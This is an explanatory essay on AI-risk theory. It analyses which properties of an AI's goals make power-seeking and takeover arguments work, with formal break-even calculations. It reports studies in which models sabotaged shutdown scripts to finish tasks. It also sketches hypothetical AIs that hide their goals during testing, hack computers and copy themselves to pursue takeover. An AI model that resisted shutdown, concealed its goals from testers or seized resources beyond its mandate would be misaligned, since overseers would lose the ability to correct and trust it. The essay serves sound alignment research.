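# Which feature of an AI's goals makes them dangerous: persistence across contexts, unboundedness, time horizon or open-ended outcomes

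## Four properties of goals that risk arguments combine

A misaligned AI system is one whose goals conflict with what people want from it. Several well-known arguments hold that such a system, if capable enough, would seek power as a means to its other goals. It would try to gain control over money, computers or people, and to keep anyone from switching it off. The extreme case is taking over the world. Most of these arguments assume a goal with four properties: it stays the same wherever the system runs, no amount of success fully satisfies it, it reaches far into the future, and it concerns the world at large. A goal can have one of these properties without the others, and an argument that needs only one is harder to rebut than an argument that needs all four.

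### Goals, policies and episodes

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The *policy* is the rule that determines what the system does based on what it observes. In a language model, the neural network is the policy. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training scores the system, such as one game, one conversation or one attempt at a programming task.

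Nobody writes a goal into a neural network by hand, so we need to define what it means for a network to have one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) counts a policy as planning towards goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, and that set is the goal.

Violet Hour, the pseudonymous writer of *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical forum post from early 2024, starts from behaviour instead. Suppose a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If the rat is then placed six steps away and walks all six to press the lever, rather than stopping after three, "the rat is trying to press the lever" predicts more than a list of its movements does. For Violet Hour, a system has a goal only if its parts push together towards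 some end in a given setting and it can get round obstacles on the way there. A cactus grows spines to keep animals off, but it lacks this flexibility, since it grows them in a greenhouse too. Violet Hour thinks language models will meet both conditions, because they push towards helping the user with whatever the prompt contains. In this literature, words like "want" and "care" are shorthand for that kind of directed behaviour and imply nothing about feelings.

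### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal as a step towards something else. Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of *instrumental convergence* in *The Superintelligent Will*. Attaining some instrumental goals raises an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those instrumental goals.

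His argument about survival goes as follows. Take an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios, if the agent still exists at that later time, it can then do things that make success more likely. So it has a reason now to see to it that it still exists then, even if it places no value whatever on its own existence. A parallel argument covers the goal itself: an agent that has lost its goal will stop working for it, which gives the agent a present reason to prevent others from changing it. Ngo and colleagues add tools, money and influence over other agents to the list, and repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". (Other researchers have since given the thesis mathematical form.)

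The survival argument fails without its easily overlooked premise about the future. Ngo and colleagues point out that survival helps an AI whose goal is to fetch a coffee only until it has fetched it.

Taken strictly, the thesis is also rather modest, because it gives an agent *a* reason to pursue survival or resources, and other reasons can outweigh it. In Violet Hour's example, someone who likes money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but won't do it unless robbery is the best option given everything they value. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue their values to a degree that would, if they succeeded, cause a permanent catastrophe for humanity. The paper finds significant obstacles for each argument it examines for this claim. Getting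 from Bostrom's thesis to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires further premises, many of them about the kind of goal the agent has.

### The same goal in every context

A *context-invariant* goal stays the same across prompts, tasks, episodes and copies of the system. A *context-dependent* goal changes with the prompt or situation that sets it. For example, a taxi driver heads for a destination on every trip, but not necessarily the same one.

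Violet Hour draws the line for AI systems in the same way, by the order of the quantifiers "every" and "some":

- In every episode there is some outcome that the system pursues (∀*e* ∃*o*).
- There is one outcome that the system pursues in every episode (∃*o* ∀*e*).

The one-outcome claim implies the weaker claim above it, but not vice versa. Violet Hour stated both claims in reply to Gillen and Barnett, who had argued that powerful AI systems would be able to achieve specific outcomes and cope with unforeseen obstacles. Their argument shows, at best, that such a system will pursue some outcome each time it runs. For example, a system might set reminders in one episode so that its user reaches a meeting next Thursday, and investigate a scientific question in another. It steers competently towards an outcome in both episodes, but the outcomes are unrelated.

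Doing what the user asks could count as a constant goal of this system, but in comments under the post, Violet Hour distinguishes constant *values* from constant preferences over outcomes. A system might rule out harmful actions in every context without ever representing "a world in which my actions did no harm" as a state to bring about. The taxi driver's rule of going where the passenger says is just as constant, yet yesterday's trip does nothing to advance today's. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. If a system came to treat the number of fulfilled requests as a quantity to increase in the world, it would have turned the rule into a preference over outcomes and would pass the stronger test.

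A company may run thousands of copies of one language model at the same time. If they all pursue the same outcome, progress by any one copy advances the goal of all the others.

### A ceiling on value and a rule for choosing

A goal is *unbounded* if more of something is always better. Wanting to be as rich as possible is an unbounded goal, while wanting the bus fare home is a *bounded* one, because a few coins will satisfy it completely. Whether a goal is bounded depends on the value function, which assigns scores to outcomes, and not on how the agent chooses among its options. A *maximiser* takes the option with the highest expected value, and a *satisficer* accepts any option whose expected value clears a set threshold. An agent can use either rule with either kind of goal.

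People often run the two together, because a maximiser with a modest goal can behave a lot like an agent with an insatiable one. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, works through the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Suppose the broomstick assigns a value of 1 to any outcome in which the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock, and 0 to every other outcome. The goal covers a single cauldron, it has a deadline, and its value cannot exceed 1. But a maximiser ranks plans by *expected* value, which here comes to

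E[*U* | plan] = 1 × P(full | plan) + 0 × P(not full | plan) = P(full | plan).

That probability never reaches 1, since the broomstick's camera or memory might be faulty. Each extra bucket raises it slightly, so a plan with one more bucket always ranks higher. If the broomstick were a satisficer that accepted any plan with an expected value of at least 0.95, it could find such a plan, carry it out and stop. But that rule wouldn't prevent it from flooding the workshop, because a flood also meets the threshold. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the same calculation for a machine whose job is to paint one car pink. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance, however much extra energy it uses.

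The example depends on there being no penalty for effort. The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Rationality Within Reason* (1992), describes an optimiser that keeps looking for a better option only while the probability of finding one, multiplied by what it would be worth, exceeds the value lost by searching. If the broomstick incurred a penalty for each bucket, it too would stop once another bucket added less expected value than the penalty removed. Schmidtz's satisficer might stop at the same point, but it would do so because what it has is good enough. Endless effort on a finite task therefore comes from maximising with no penalty for effort, and a ceiling on value does not by itself prevent it.

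### How far ahead a goal reaches

The *goal horizon* is how far into the future an agent cares about outcomes. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists an adequate horizon as a separate requirement. It must be long enough for a takeover to succeed and for the agent to then use the resulting power for its goal. For example, taking over the world wouldn't help an agent deliver coffee due in five minutes if a takeover takes longer than that. The required horizon therefore depends on how fast a takeover could happen, and Carlsmith considers the case for expecting AIs to have a long enough horizon somewhat hazy.

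A *beyond-episode* goal concerns what happens after a training episode ends, even if that is soon. If the episode is a two-minute conversation, a reminder for Thursday's meeting takes effect days after it ends. But if training scored a system on a whole year of running a company, a goal about next month could still fall inside the episode.

The goal horizon is different from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports for new models. METR's figure measures ability. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model might complete a twelve-hour programming task but have no goals concerning anything that happens after the last test passes. A short task can also serve a long-term goal, as when someone takes a minute to sign a will that concerns the decades after their death.

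### What a goal ranks

The *outcome space* is the set of things that a goal ranks from better to worse. For a chess program, these are positions on a board. The opponent's electricity supply is not part of any position, so the program has no preference about it. For someone who campaigns against malaria, they are states of the world. Carlsmith also makes it a separate condition that some part of the system's motivation aims at causing outcomes in the world, because the usual argument for expecting power-seeking is that power helps to cause them.

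A goal about the world can still be small, such as having one cup of coffee on a particular desk. But traffic, a power cut or someone switching the AI off can all affect whether the coffee arrives, though none of them can affect whether a given chess position is a win.

### How authors combine the properties

Few authors distinguish all four properties. Ngo and colleagues are most interested in *broadly-scoped goals*, which apply to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". Long timeframes concern goal horizon, wide ranges of tasks and unprecedented situations concern invariance, and large scale falls somewhere between having no upper limit and ranging over the whole world. Because the list uses "or", a goal needs only one of these features to meet the definition as written.

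The leading example from Ngo and colleagues shows that a goal can have one of these properties without the others. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English, and then followed instructions in French as well. Its goal applied across situations but involved no long timeframe or large scale. By the quantifier test, it didn't even involve a single outcome, since each instruction called for a different one. Their argument about power-seeking, however, relies on a narrower class of goals, those whose subgoals operate on much larger scales and time horizons. They connect the two through an analogy with people, who grow up seeking the approval of those around them. Some go on to seek the approval of strangers across the world or of later generations, so a goal that starts small can expand in several of these ways at once. Whether training does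 this to AI systems is an empirical question.

Violet Hour joins the properties with "and", where Ngo and colleagues use "or". *Consequentialist preferences* are preferences over outcomes that are both context-independent and beyond-episode. For example, a policy has them if it values a world with more diamonds, does so in every episode, and cares about the diamonds that exist after the episode ends. The definition does not require the preferences to be unbounded, so a policy that in every episode wanted one particular diamond to be in a museum next century would qualify.

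Carlsmith uses "consequentialism" for the condition about outcomes alone and counts the horizon separately, though in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* he too writes of "long-term consequentialist" motivations as a single thing that developers need not build. An older contrast, in Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), combines more properties. It compares a system that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users with a "Sovereign" that plans for the long term and directs its own open-ended operations, so the two differ in the source of the goal, its horizon and its open-endedness all at once.

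Critics of risk arguments can also combine the four properties. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios treat an agent as a unitary optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas the context of the whole conversation guides a chatbot's answers. If that is right, it counts against persistence across contexts, but a goal could still have the other three properties within one long conversation.

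The table below scores eight goals. The paperclips, the digits of pi and the grains of sand come from a single sentence of Bostrom's about how simple an AI's sole final goal could be, but they differ from one another. "Unbounded" refers only to the value function, so a maximiser or a satisficer could have any of these goals.

| Goal | Same in every context? | Unbounded? | Long goal horizon? | Outcome space |
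|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the number of paperclips in all of the future it can affect | Yes | Yes | Yes | The world at large |
| Calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strings of digits |
| Count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay | Yes | No | No, ends with the count | Part of the world: one island |
| Always keep this room at 20°C | Yes | No | Yes | Part of the world: one room |
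| Maximise profit for whichever client the prompt names | No | Yes | Depends on the prompt | Part of the world: one client's accounts |
| Get the user to next Thursday's meeting on time | No | No | No, a few days, though beyond the episode | Part of the world: one person's week |
| Fetch a coffee within five minutes | No | No | No | Part of the world: one cup |
| Win this chess match | No | No | No, ends with the match | Positions on a board |

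Some of these entries depend on exactly how the goal is defined. The room goal is bounded if its value is the share of time the room spends at 20°C, which cannot exceed 100%. If its value is the total number of minutes at 20°C, each additional minute adds value, so the goal is unbounded unless time is limited.

Within a single conversation, the client goal is as unbounded as the paperclip goal, since more profit is always better. But unlike the paperclip goal, it can change from one conversation to the next. If one copy of the system quietly gathered resources for its client, another copy might then work against it on behalf of a competitor.

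## The view that the danger needs a goal that stays the same across contexts

On this view, a misaligned system becomes a serious threat only once it has a goal that stays the same across contexts.

### Patience, cooperation and correction

Behaving well for the sake of a later payoff makes sense only if the system still wants the payoff when it arrives. Suppose an AI does honest work in a thousand conversations because it expects its operators to then trust it with a company's bank account, which it wants to spend on paperclips. If the prompt in the conversation where it gets the account gives it the goal of cutting the electricity bill, it will cut the bill and buy no paperclips. Violet Hour relies on this point in *Two Tales of AI Takeover* to argue that a system that only pretends to be aligned during training has to work out how to act in each training task from a goal that it holds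 in all of them.

Violet Hour uses an infected ant to illustrate what happens without a goal that stays the same across contexts. Every night, a parasite makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and so complete the parasite's life cycle. By day the ant forages as usual. Each behaviour serves some end quite well, but the climbing undoes the foraging. An AI could likewise be very good at getting round obstacles to whatever goal it has at the moment, yet achieve little over a month because its goals conflict.

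A goal can give a system a reason to be patient even if the system has that goal only some of the time. A commenter under *Two Tales* imagines a system that wants paperclips in 5% of its training episodes. In those episodes it has a reason to behave well, because bad behaviour would lead training to weaken the goal, and the system would then end up pursuing something else. The argument seems right, but it depends on the same goal returning each time and concerning what happens after the episode. If the system wanted paperclips in one episode, staples in another and never the same thing twice, waiting would not advance any of its goals.

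A shared goal also makes cooperation easier. One copy can give all its money to another, or let an operator delete it, if that makes the outcome they all want more likely. Copies with different goals have to bargain, and each needs something to offer and a reason to trust the others. The same commenter thinks this obstacle is small, because such copies might cooperate through *timeless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons as it does. Each copy might also prefer a world run by some other copy's goal to a world run by people. That last claim looks doubtful when goals compete for the same resources, since whatever is used for one goal is unavailable for the others.

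A goal that stays the same across contexts is also harder to correct. If an operator finds that an agent told to maximise sales is lying to customers, the operator can add a sentence forbidding lies, and every session that starts from the new prompt has the new goal. But if training has given the system a goal of its own, which it pursues whatever the prompt contains, it will treat the new sentence as another obstacle to work around. The operator would have to retrain the system, and the system would have a reason to resist.

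### The wrapper-mind

The purest case of a persistent goal is what the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist calls a *wrapper-mind*. Its outermost loop contains a fixed final goal and uses all the mind's other abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning new facts, to pursue that goal. The mind can revise any belief about the world, but no belief, argument or experience can change its goal.

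According to nostalgebraist, people differ from wrapper-minds because their goals change as their understanding grows. A child who loves spaceships at eight might study astronautical engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. A wrapper-mind built around the eight-year-old's goal would still be pursuing it after thirty thousand years, even if it had long since realised that the original idea of a spaceship was confused. A fixed goal with a hundred components would give a mind the same structure as a simple one.

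Nobody could talk a wrapper-mind out of its goal. nostalgebraist also expects it to push the world to whatever extreme scores best by its own standard, which would probably be terrible by almost any other standard, even that of someone who shares most of its preferences. Every other agent, including any wrapper-mind with a different goal, would therefore have reason to oppose it.

Only part of this follows from the goal being fixed. A machine whose fixed goal is to keep one room at 20°C also has a wrapper structure, and people could not argue it out of that goal. Any tendency to extremes would have to come from how it pursues the goal and how much more it could gain.

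Being fixed is also a slightly stronger condition than being context-invariant. A system might want the same outcome across all prompts and copies this year, then give it up next year after hearing a good argument. nostalgebraist hopes for AIs that are morally uncertain and open to persuasion in this way, and such an AI could have quite stable goals from day to day. A fixed goal also doesn't always rule out correction. Stuart Russell has proposed systems that have the fixed goal of satisfying human preferences but remain uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a system has a reason to accept correction because it can learn more about what its goal requires.

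nostalgebraist's main question was why anyone should expect training to produce a wrapper-mind in the first place. Humans pull far ahead of other apes in what they can do, yet they have no fixed outer goal, and they don't seem any closer to having one than other apes are. They reason about means and ends in every part of life without subordinating all of it to a single end. In game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, engineers deliberately put a neural network inside a search procedure with a fixed objective, but the network plays well even without it. There is a familiar argument that an agent with a fixed goal will protect that goal from change. It explains why a wrapper-mind would stay one, which leaves open how it became one.

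The forum dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* narrows the disagreement further. The more sceptical participant grants that an AI able to complete a six-month machine-learning project, working roughly as a person would, must be able to identify an objective, break it into parts, plan towards them and revise the plan as results come in. But this participant doubts that these abilities imply a single goal that the AI optimises across all contexts. Violet Hour found the same gap in Gillen and Barnett's argument.

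### Why expect one?

One of the better answers nostalgebraist received is that a system could start with shifting goals and end with a fixed one. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants very different things. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two might agree to become a single new agent with a compromise goal, since both would prefer that to undoing each other's work every month. Every version of Alice agrees that a stable goal would be best, though they disagree about which one.

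This argument works only if Alice cares, while she is human, about what happens after the next full moon. A chatbot instance that wants only to fix one bug before the conversation ends has no reason to oppose whatever the next instance wants. The werewolf answer therefore assumes a long time horizon, and explains how a system with several long-term goals might end up with a single one.

Another commenter argued that a system can change the world a great deal only if its actions add up instead of cancelling out. On this view, the larger the effect, the closer the system's behaviour must be to that of an agent with one goal. This is probably the best reason to connect persistence with catastrophe specifically, because taking over the world is about as large an effect as there is. But it doesn't establish how many contexts the goal has to span, since a single run that lasted a year could contain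 all the actions that need to add up.

The argument from large effects also doesn't show that the goal has to be perfectly constant. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes "pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about some outcome in a range of circumstances but don't take every effective opportunity to do so. Pseudo-agents form a spectrum with thermostats at one end. People are on it too, since no physical system could do the computations that exact utility maximisation requires. The argument implies that systems further along the spectrum are more able to carry out a takeover, but how far along a system must be before it could do so is an open question.

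Other replies dropped the claim that early systems will be wrapper-minds. One commenter thought it coherent to believe that the first AI to transform the economy probably won't have a single final goal but that a sufficiently advanced AI will have one. Another, responding to a follow-up post, thought the real disagreement was over whether AIs without fixed goals would build AIs with them. They might, on this view, because an agent that never changes its mind is an efficient way to get something done. If they do, showing that today's systems have no fixed goal is only limited reassurance.

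Finally, some replied that the question did not matter much, because a mind that keeps changing its goals will still seek resources and survival most of the time. They said theorists assume fixed goals mainly because fixed goals are easier to analyse.

### Goals that a situation switches on

*Shard theory*, which is associated with the researcher Alex Turner, is an account of how learning systems acquire values. It is an alternative to the wrapper-mind. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations and inactive in others. For example, parents' love for their child responds to features of the child they know, even if they call that love unconditional. It might not respond if a machine replaced the child's mind with Napoleon's.

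In the comments under *Two Tales*, Violet Hour uses this picture to sketch how a language model could be reliably harmless without wanting any particular outcome in every context:

1. A child asks the model for help with a broken program, and the model forms an internal description of the situation.
2. The description activates some shards, such as one for solving coding problems and one for being considerate.
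3. Each active shard pushes for actions of a certain kind. The coding shard brings a common error to mind, and the considerate one brings encouraging words.
4. Together they generate a short list of possible replies, and something like a weighted vote picks one.

Preferences over outcomes appear only in the last step, and they concern this child and this program. Without a request, the model need not prefer one state of the world to another. Violet Hour offers this as a coherent possibility and does not claim that future systems will work this way.

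A commenter replied that harm is a fact about what happens in the world, so a system that reliably avoids options leading to harm prefers futures without harm, whether it rejects those options or never thinks of them. Harmlessness would then be a persistent preference over outcomes after all.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system would tell one lie today to prevent a hundred tomorrow. A system whose goal is a world with fewer lies would tell it. A system in which a learned concept of honesty merely filters the available actions would refuse, and it would have no reason to gain power over other speakers. Both are consistent across contexts, but only the first has a goal that power would help it achieve. Violet Hour's distinction therefore seems to survive the objection, although it depends on internal workings that a system's everyday behaviour may not reveal.

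Shards might eventually combine into a fairly unified goal that keeps something of each. One commenter agreed with nostalgebraist that the values of real learning systems vary and depend heavily on the situation, but expected those values to negotiate. If the parts were intelligent enough, they should settle on a joint policy that no part could improve on without making another worse off, and the whole would then act as though it had one utility function.

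### Can each instance work it out afresh?

The view that persistence matters little was stated most clearly in 2025, in the comments under *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a write-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had studied a test in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. They found that the sabotage stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

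One of the write-up's authors distinguished two reasons a model might resist shutdown in such a test. Shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, or training might have made it seek to preserve itself in general. The author thought that the task alone explained the results. The author considered a model that adopts the goal it is given in context to be a powerful and dangerous tool, whereas a model with an intrinsic goal that carries over between contexts was "a dangerous agent in its own right".

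A critic of the write-up disputed that this difference was central. The critic argued that if the model were given a new utility function each time it started, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown would best serve almost all of these functions, and each instance could work this out from scratch and act on it. The system would then consistently seek power even though its final goals changed, without any continuity or sense of identity between instances. For the behaviour to become more general, the critic argued, the model only has to think harder and notice that the same means help with more tasks.

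The author called this a crux, because if people can set the goal in each session, they can also set constraints that override it. An operator might write, as the most important instruction, that the system must never do anything its creators would disapprove of if they were fully informed, and put the user's task below it. The author expected this to get easier with more capable models, because they should understand the instruction better.

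The critic thought such patches would be too narrow. An instruction that stops a model from preventing its own shutdown won't necessarily stop it from reporting its user to the government, and nobody can list every harmful means in advance. Another participant asked whether a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have removed the shutdown resistance. The reply was that it wouldn't, because the user's intent was unclear in such a strange situation and the model sometimes treated disabling the shutdown script as the real test. This is a difficulty for the author's proposal, which relies on general instructions to cover cases that nobody foresaw.

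There is also some evidence that where an instruction appears affects whether models obey it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that the thirteen models it covers were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. An operator would normally put an overriding constraint there.

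The critic's argument requires most sessions to give the AI a goal that power would help it achieve. Many everyday requests don't, because they are short-term or limited in scope, which has nothing to do with persistence. Power gained in one session is also of little use to the next if the next has a different goal. But the critic does show that a single session with the wrong sort of goal could be dangerous on its own, which the other side leaves out.

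The author's proposal requires one disposition to stay the same in every context, that of putting the overriding constraint first. This is a constant rule, like the taxi driver's, and it doesn't require the AI to prefer the same outcome in every context. If training failed to instil the disposition reliably, the goals would still come from the prompt, but the operator would have less control over them than it appears.

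### A million instances

Some invented numbers help to separate the effects of persistence from the question of how often dangerous goals arise. Suppose a company runs a million instances of one model. In the *independent* case, each instance gets its goal from its own prompt and has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a dangerous one. The chance that at least one instance does is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%.

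In the *shared* case, all the instances have the same goal from training, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is dangerous.

| | Independent goals | One shared goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of dangerous instances | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | about 63% | 0.0001% |
| Number of dangerous instances when there are any | usually one or two | 1,000,000 |
| Can they easily act together? | No, their goals differ | Yes |

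The expected number of failures is the same whether or not the goal persists across contexts. Persistence changes how the failures are correlated, so its effect on the risk of takeover depends on how much better a million cooperating instances would do than one.

Let *a* be the chance that a dangerous instance acting alone takes over, and *b* the chance that a million acting together do. If *a* is small, the risk is about *a* with independent goals and *b*/1,000,000 with a shared goal, so the shared goal is more dangerous only if *b* is more than a million times *a*. If a lone instance had a one-in-a-thousand chance, independent goals would be at least a thousand times as dangerous as a shared one. Nearly all the risk would come from the shared goal if a lone instance had practically no chance.

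The case for persistence is therefore strongest where takeover is hard. Carlsmith observes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many ways. If takeover were that easy, one instance would be enough, and it would matter little whether other instances agreed with it.

The probabilities are set equal only to isolate the correlation, and the real ones could differ enormously. If there were a 10% chance that training instils a dangerous shared goal, the risk from that goal would be *b*/10, which could easily exceed the risk from stray prompts.

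Whether instances share a goal also affects testing. If the company tested a thousand instances with independent goals, it would have only about a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous one. If all instances shared a goal, testing one would reveal the goal of all of them, provided the goal shows in its behaviour. But a persistent goal also gives a system a reason to hide it during a test, so that it can pursue the goal later.

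### Copying the context

The calculation assumes that a dangerous instance stays alone. The commenter under *Two Tales* who imagined the part-time paperclip maximiser also described how it might create others. In this scenario, an innocuous page of text with a typo turns one instance into a paperclip maximiser. It hacks some computers, starts new instances of the same model, and gives each the same page, followed by an update on where it is and what it is doing. Eventually it writes a new paperclip maximiser from scratch, and that program takes over.

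This is a serious problem for the claim that training has to supply the persistent goal. Let *c* be the chance that a dangerous instance spreads its context to about a million others. In the independent case, the risk of takeover by this route is roughly *c* × *b*, compared with *b*/1,000,000 in the shared case. Independent goals are therefore more dangerous if copying succeeds more than one time in a million.

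The scenario has weak points. If a typo can give the model a goal, another change in the text might remove it. Hacking into computers takes many steps, each of which adds text to the context, and the goal has to persist through all of them. The update at the end of the copied page also changes each clone's context. Some goals wouldn't carry over to the clones even if the text were copied exactly. An instance that wants *its own* answer to get top marks would create clones that each want top marks for themselves, so they would all be rivals. The paperclip example conveniently avoids this problem because it doesn't matter who makes the paperclips.

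The dangerous instance would also have to do the early work alone, possibly while other instances with ordinary goals monitored it. Once it succeeded, the clones would share a goal and have the advantages in patience and cooperation that a shared goal brings. The scenario therefore still depends on a goal that persists across many instances, but one instance supplies that goal after training.

Another commenter in the same discussion concluded from Violet Hour's argument that developers should build each input from only the task, vetted reference material and the necessary results of earlier steps. They should leave out any record of the system's previous thoughts, which might carry a goal from one run into the next. The commenter also recommended short episodes that end in something people can check. These rules would make it much harder for an AI instance to spread its context through a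 company's own systems, but they would do nothing on computers the instance had already hacked, because there it would be writing the prompts itself.

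## The view that the danger is unbounded maximisation

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory honestly and expects to make a million paperclips before its owners replace it. It also sees a way to take over the world, but the plan would almost certainly fail, and the owners would then switch the AI off. If the AI wants a million paperclips and no more, it has no reason to try. If it always wants more, it compares a million with the number it could make using the whole planet's resources, multiplied by its small chance of getting them. The case for blaming unbounded maximisation is that the number of possible paperclips is so large that attempting the takeover nearly always gives the higher expected total.

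An AI with an unbounded goal would come into conflict with people even if it had nothing against them. AI Impacts gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree to make red cubes, but they would compete for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

### The break-even success probability

Let *S* be the value that the AI places on a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one, and *B* the value of its best harmless option. If an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, its expected value is *qS* + (1 − *q*)*F*. A maximiser prefers the attempt when

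*qS* + (1 − *q*)*F* > *B*.

Subtracting *F* from both sides gives *q*(*S* − *F*) > *B* − *F*. As long as success is better than failure, dividing by *S* − *F* shows that the attempt wins whenever *q* exceeds the *break-even success probability*

*q*\* = (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

The formula condenses the incentives that Carlsmith lists in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He asks how content the AI would be without a takeover (*B*), how much it would value having taken over (*S*), how much it dislikes failing (*F*) and how likely it is to succeed (*q*). Any reluctance to do what a takeover involves, such as lying or killing, lowers *S*. *S* is also the value of a takeover that is actually available to the AI. Someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom but see little point in ruling it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to conquer it.

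The units of value don't matter, because multiplying *B*, *S* and *F* by the same positive number leaves *q*\* unchanged. The position of the harmless option on the scale from failure to success determines *q*\*. The table gives invented values for four goals, with *F* = 0 for all of them.

| Goal | Is there a ceiling? | *B* | *S* | *q*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paperclips | No | 10⁶ | 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
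| At least one paperclip exists | Yes | 0.999 | 0.999999 | about 0.999 |
| At least 10²⁰ paperclips exist | Yes | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | about 0.000001 |
| Logarithm (base 10) of one plus the number of paperclips | No | 6 | 20 | 0.3 |

The AI that simply counts paperclips attempts a takeover if its chance of success is better than one in a hundred trillion. Its owners could let it make a thousand times as many paperclips, but that would raise the threshold *q*\* only to 10⁻¹¹. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) calculates that if an AI values resources linearly and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe will keep it from trying.

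A ceiling on value does not guarantee safety, though. The goal of having at least 10²⁰ paperclips is as bounded as the goal of having one, but the AI has almost no chance of reaching it harmlessly, so it would attempt a takeover even with a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of success. A goal without a ceiling can also leave the AI fairly cautious. If value rises with the logarithm of the number of paperclips, each extra point of value takes ten times as many paperclips as the last, and the AI would attempt a takeover only with at least a 30% chance of success.

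Forethought shows that however much people offer an AI with an unbounded goal, and however unlikely its rebellion is to succeed, some possible payoff would be large enough to make it rebel. But that payoff may be larger than the world can supply. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the logarithmic AI would rebel only for more than 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ paperclips, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So the argument from unboundedness depends on how many times more a takeover would be worth to the AI than its best harmless option. That ratio is enormous for a linear goal and small for a goal with a low ceiling.

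The payoff from a failed takeover matters as much as the payoff from a successful one. A misaligned AI that openly starts making paperclips will probably be shut down or retrained, which is about what would happen to it after a failed takeover. *B* is then close to *F*, so *q*\* is close to zero whatever the shape of the goal. Even an AI that wants only one paperclip has nothing to lose by rebelling if its owners will never let it have one.

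### A single paperclip

The main objection to blaming unboundedness is a case that Bostrom described in 2014. An AI tasked with making at least one paperclip makes one, then takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make spares in case it is wrong. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI that only wants one car to be red might build defences around it so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

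In the table, the AI with this goal gains only 0.000999 from a takeover that is certain to succeed. It breaks even at about a 99.9% chance of success, so it attempts a takeover if it thinks its chance is 99.99%, but not if it thinks its chance is 90%. Bostrom's case therefore shows that a bounded goal can lead to takeover, but only if takeover is almost certain to work.

Or so it seems if *F* is zero, which assumes that a failed takeover costs the AI its paperclip. It might not. The AI could make the paperclip first and rebel afterwards, and the paperclip might well survive the AI's defeat. If the AI is still 99.8% confident that a paperclip would exist after a failure, then

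*q*\* = (0.999 − 0.998)/(0.999999 − 0.998) ≈ 0.5.

If the AI would lose nothing by failing, *q*\* is zero. A bounded goal therefore deters takeover only if the AI stands to lose what it already has.

Carlsmith replies in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that an AI could easily care about something else as well. Suppose you want to spend the next week with your family and also want one paperclip to exist. Taking over the world would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and building infrastructure. You would probably stay, make the paperclip, and accept being slightly less sure that it exists. If the week is worth 0.01 on the scale where the paperclip is worth 1, staying is worth 1.009 and a successful takeover 0.999999. The break-even probability is then above 1, so even a takeover certain to succeed would be worse than staying. A defender of Bostrom's case could imagine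 an AI so powerful that it could take over without missing the week, but Carlsmith points out that this assumes even more power than the original story did. He thinks the silliness of the example shows how little Bostrom imagined an AI would have to give up to take over.

In Carlsmith's example, a mixture of motives keeps the AI from attempting takeover. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a mixture can instead make takeover more attractive, because the sum of a satiable preference and an insatiable one is insatiable. A diver who has enough oxygen stops wanting more, but still wants to make the world better, and no amount of improvement fully satisfies that wish. The more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them can never be fully satisfied.

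The two cases differ because a wish to spend a week with the family conflicts with a month-long takeover campaign, while a wish for more resources doesn't conflict with takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI needn't choose between Earth's resources and those elsewhere when it can have both.

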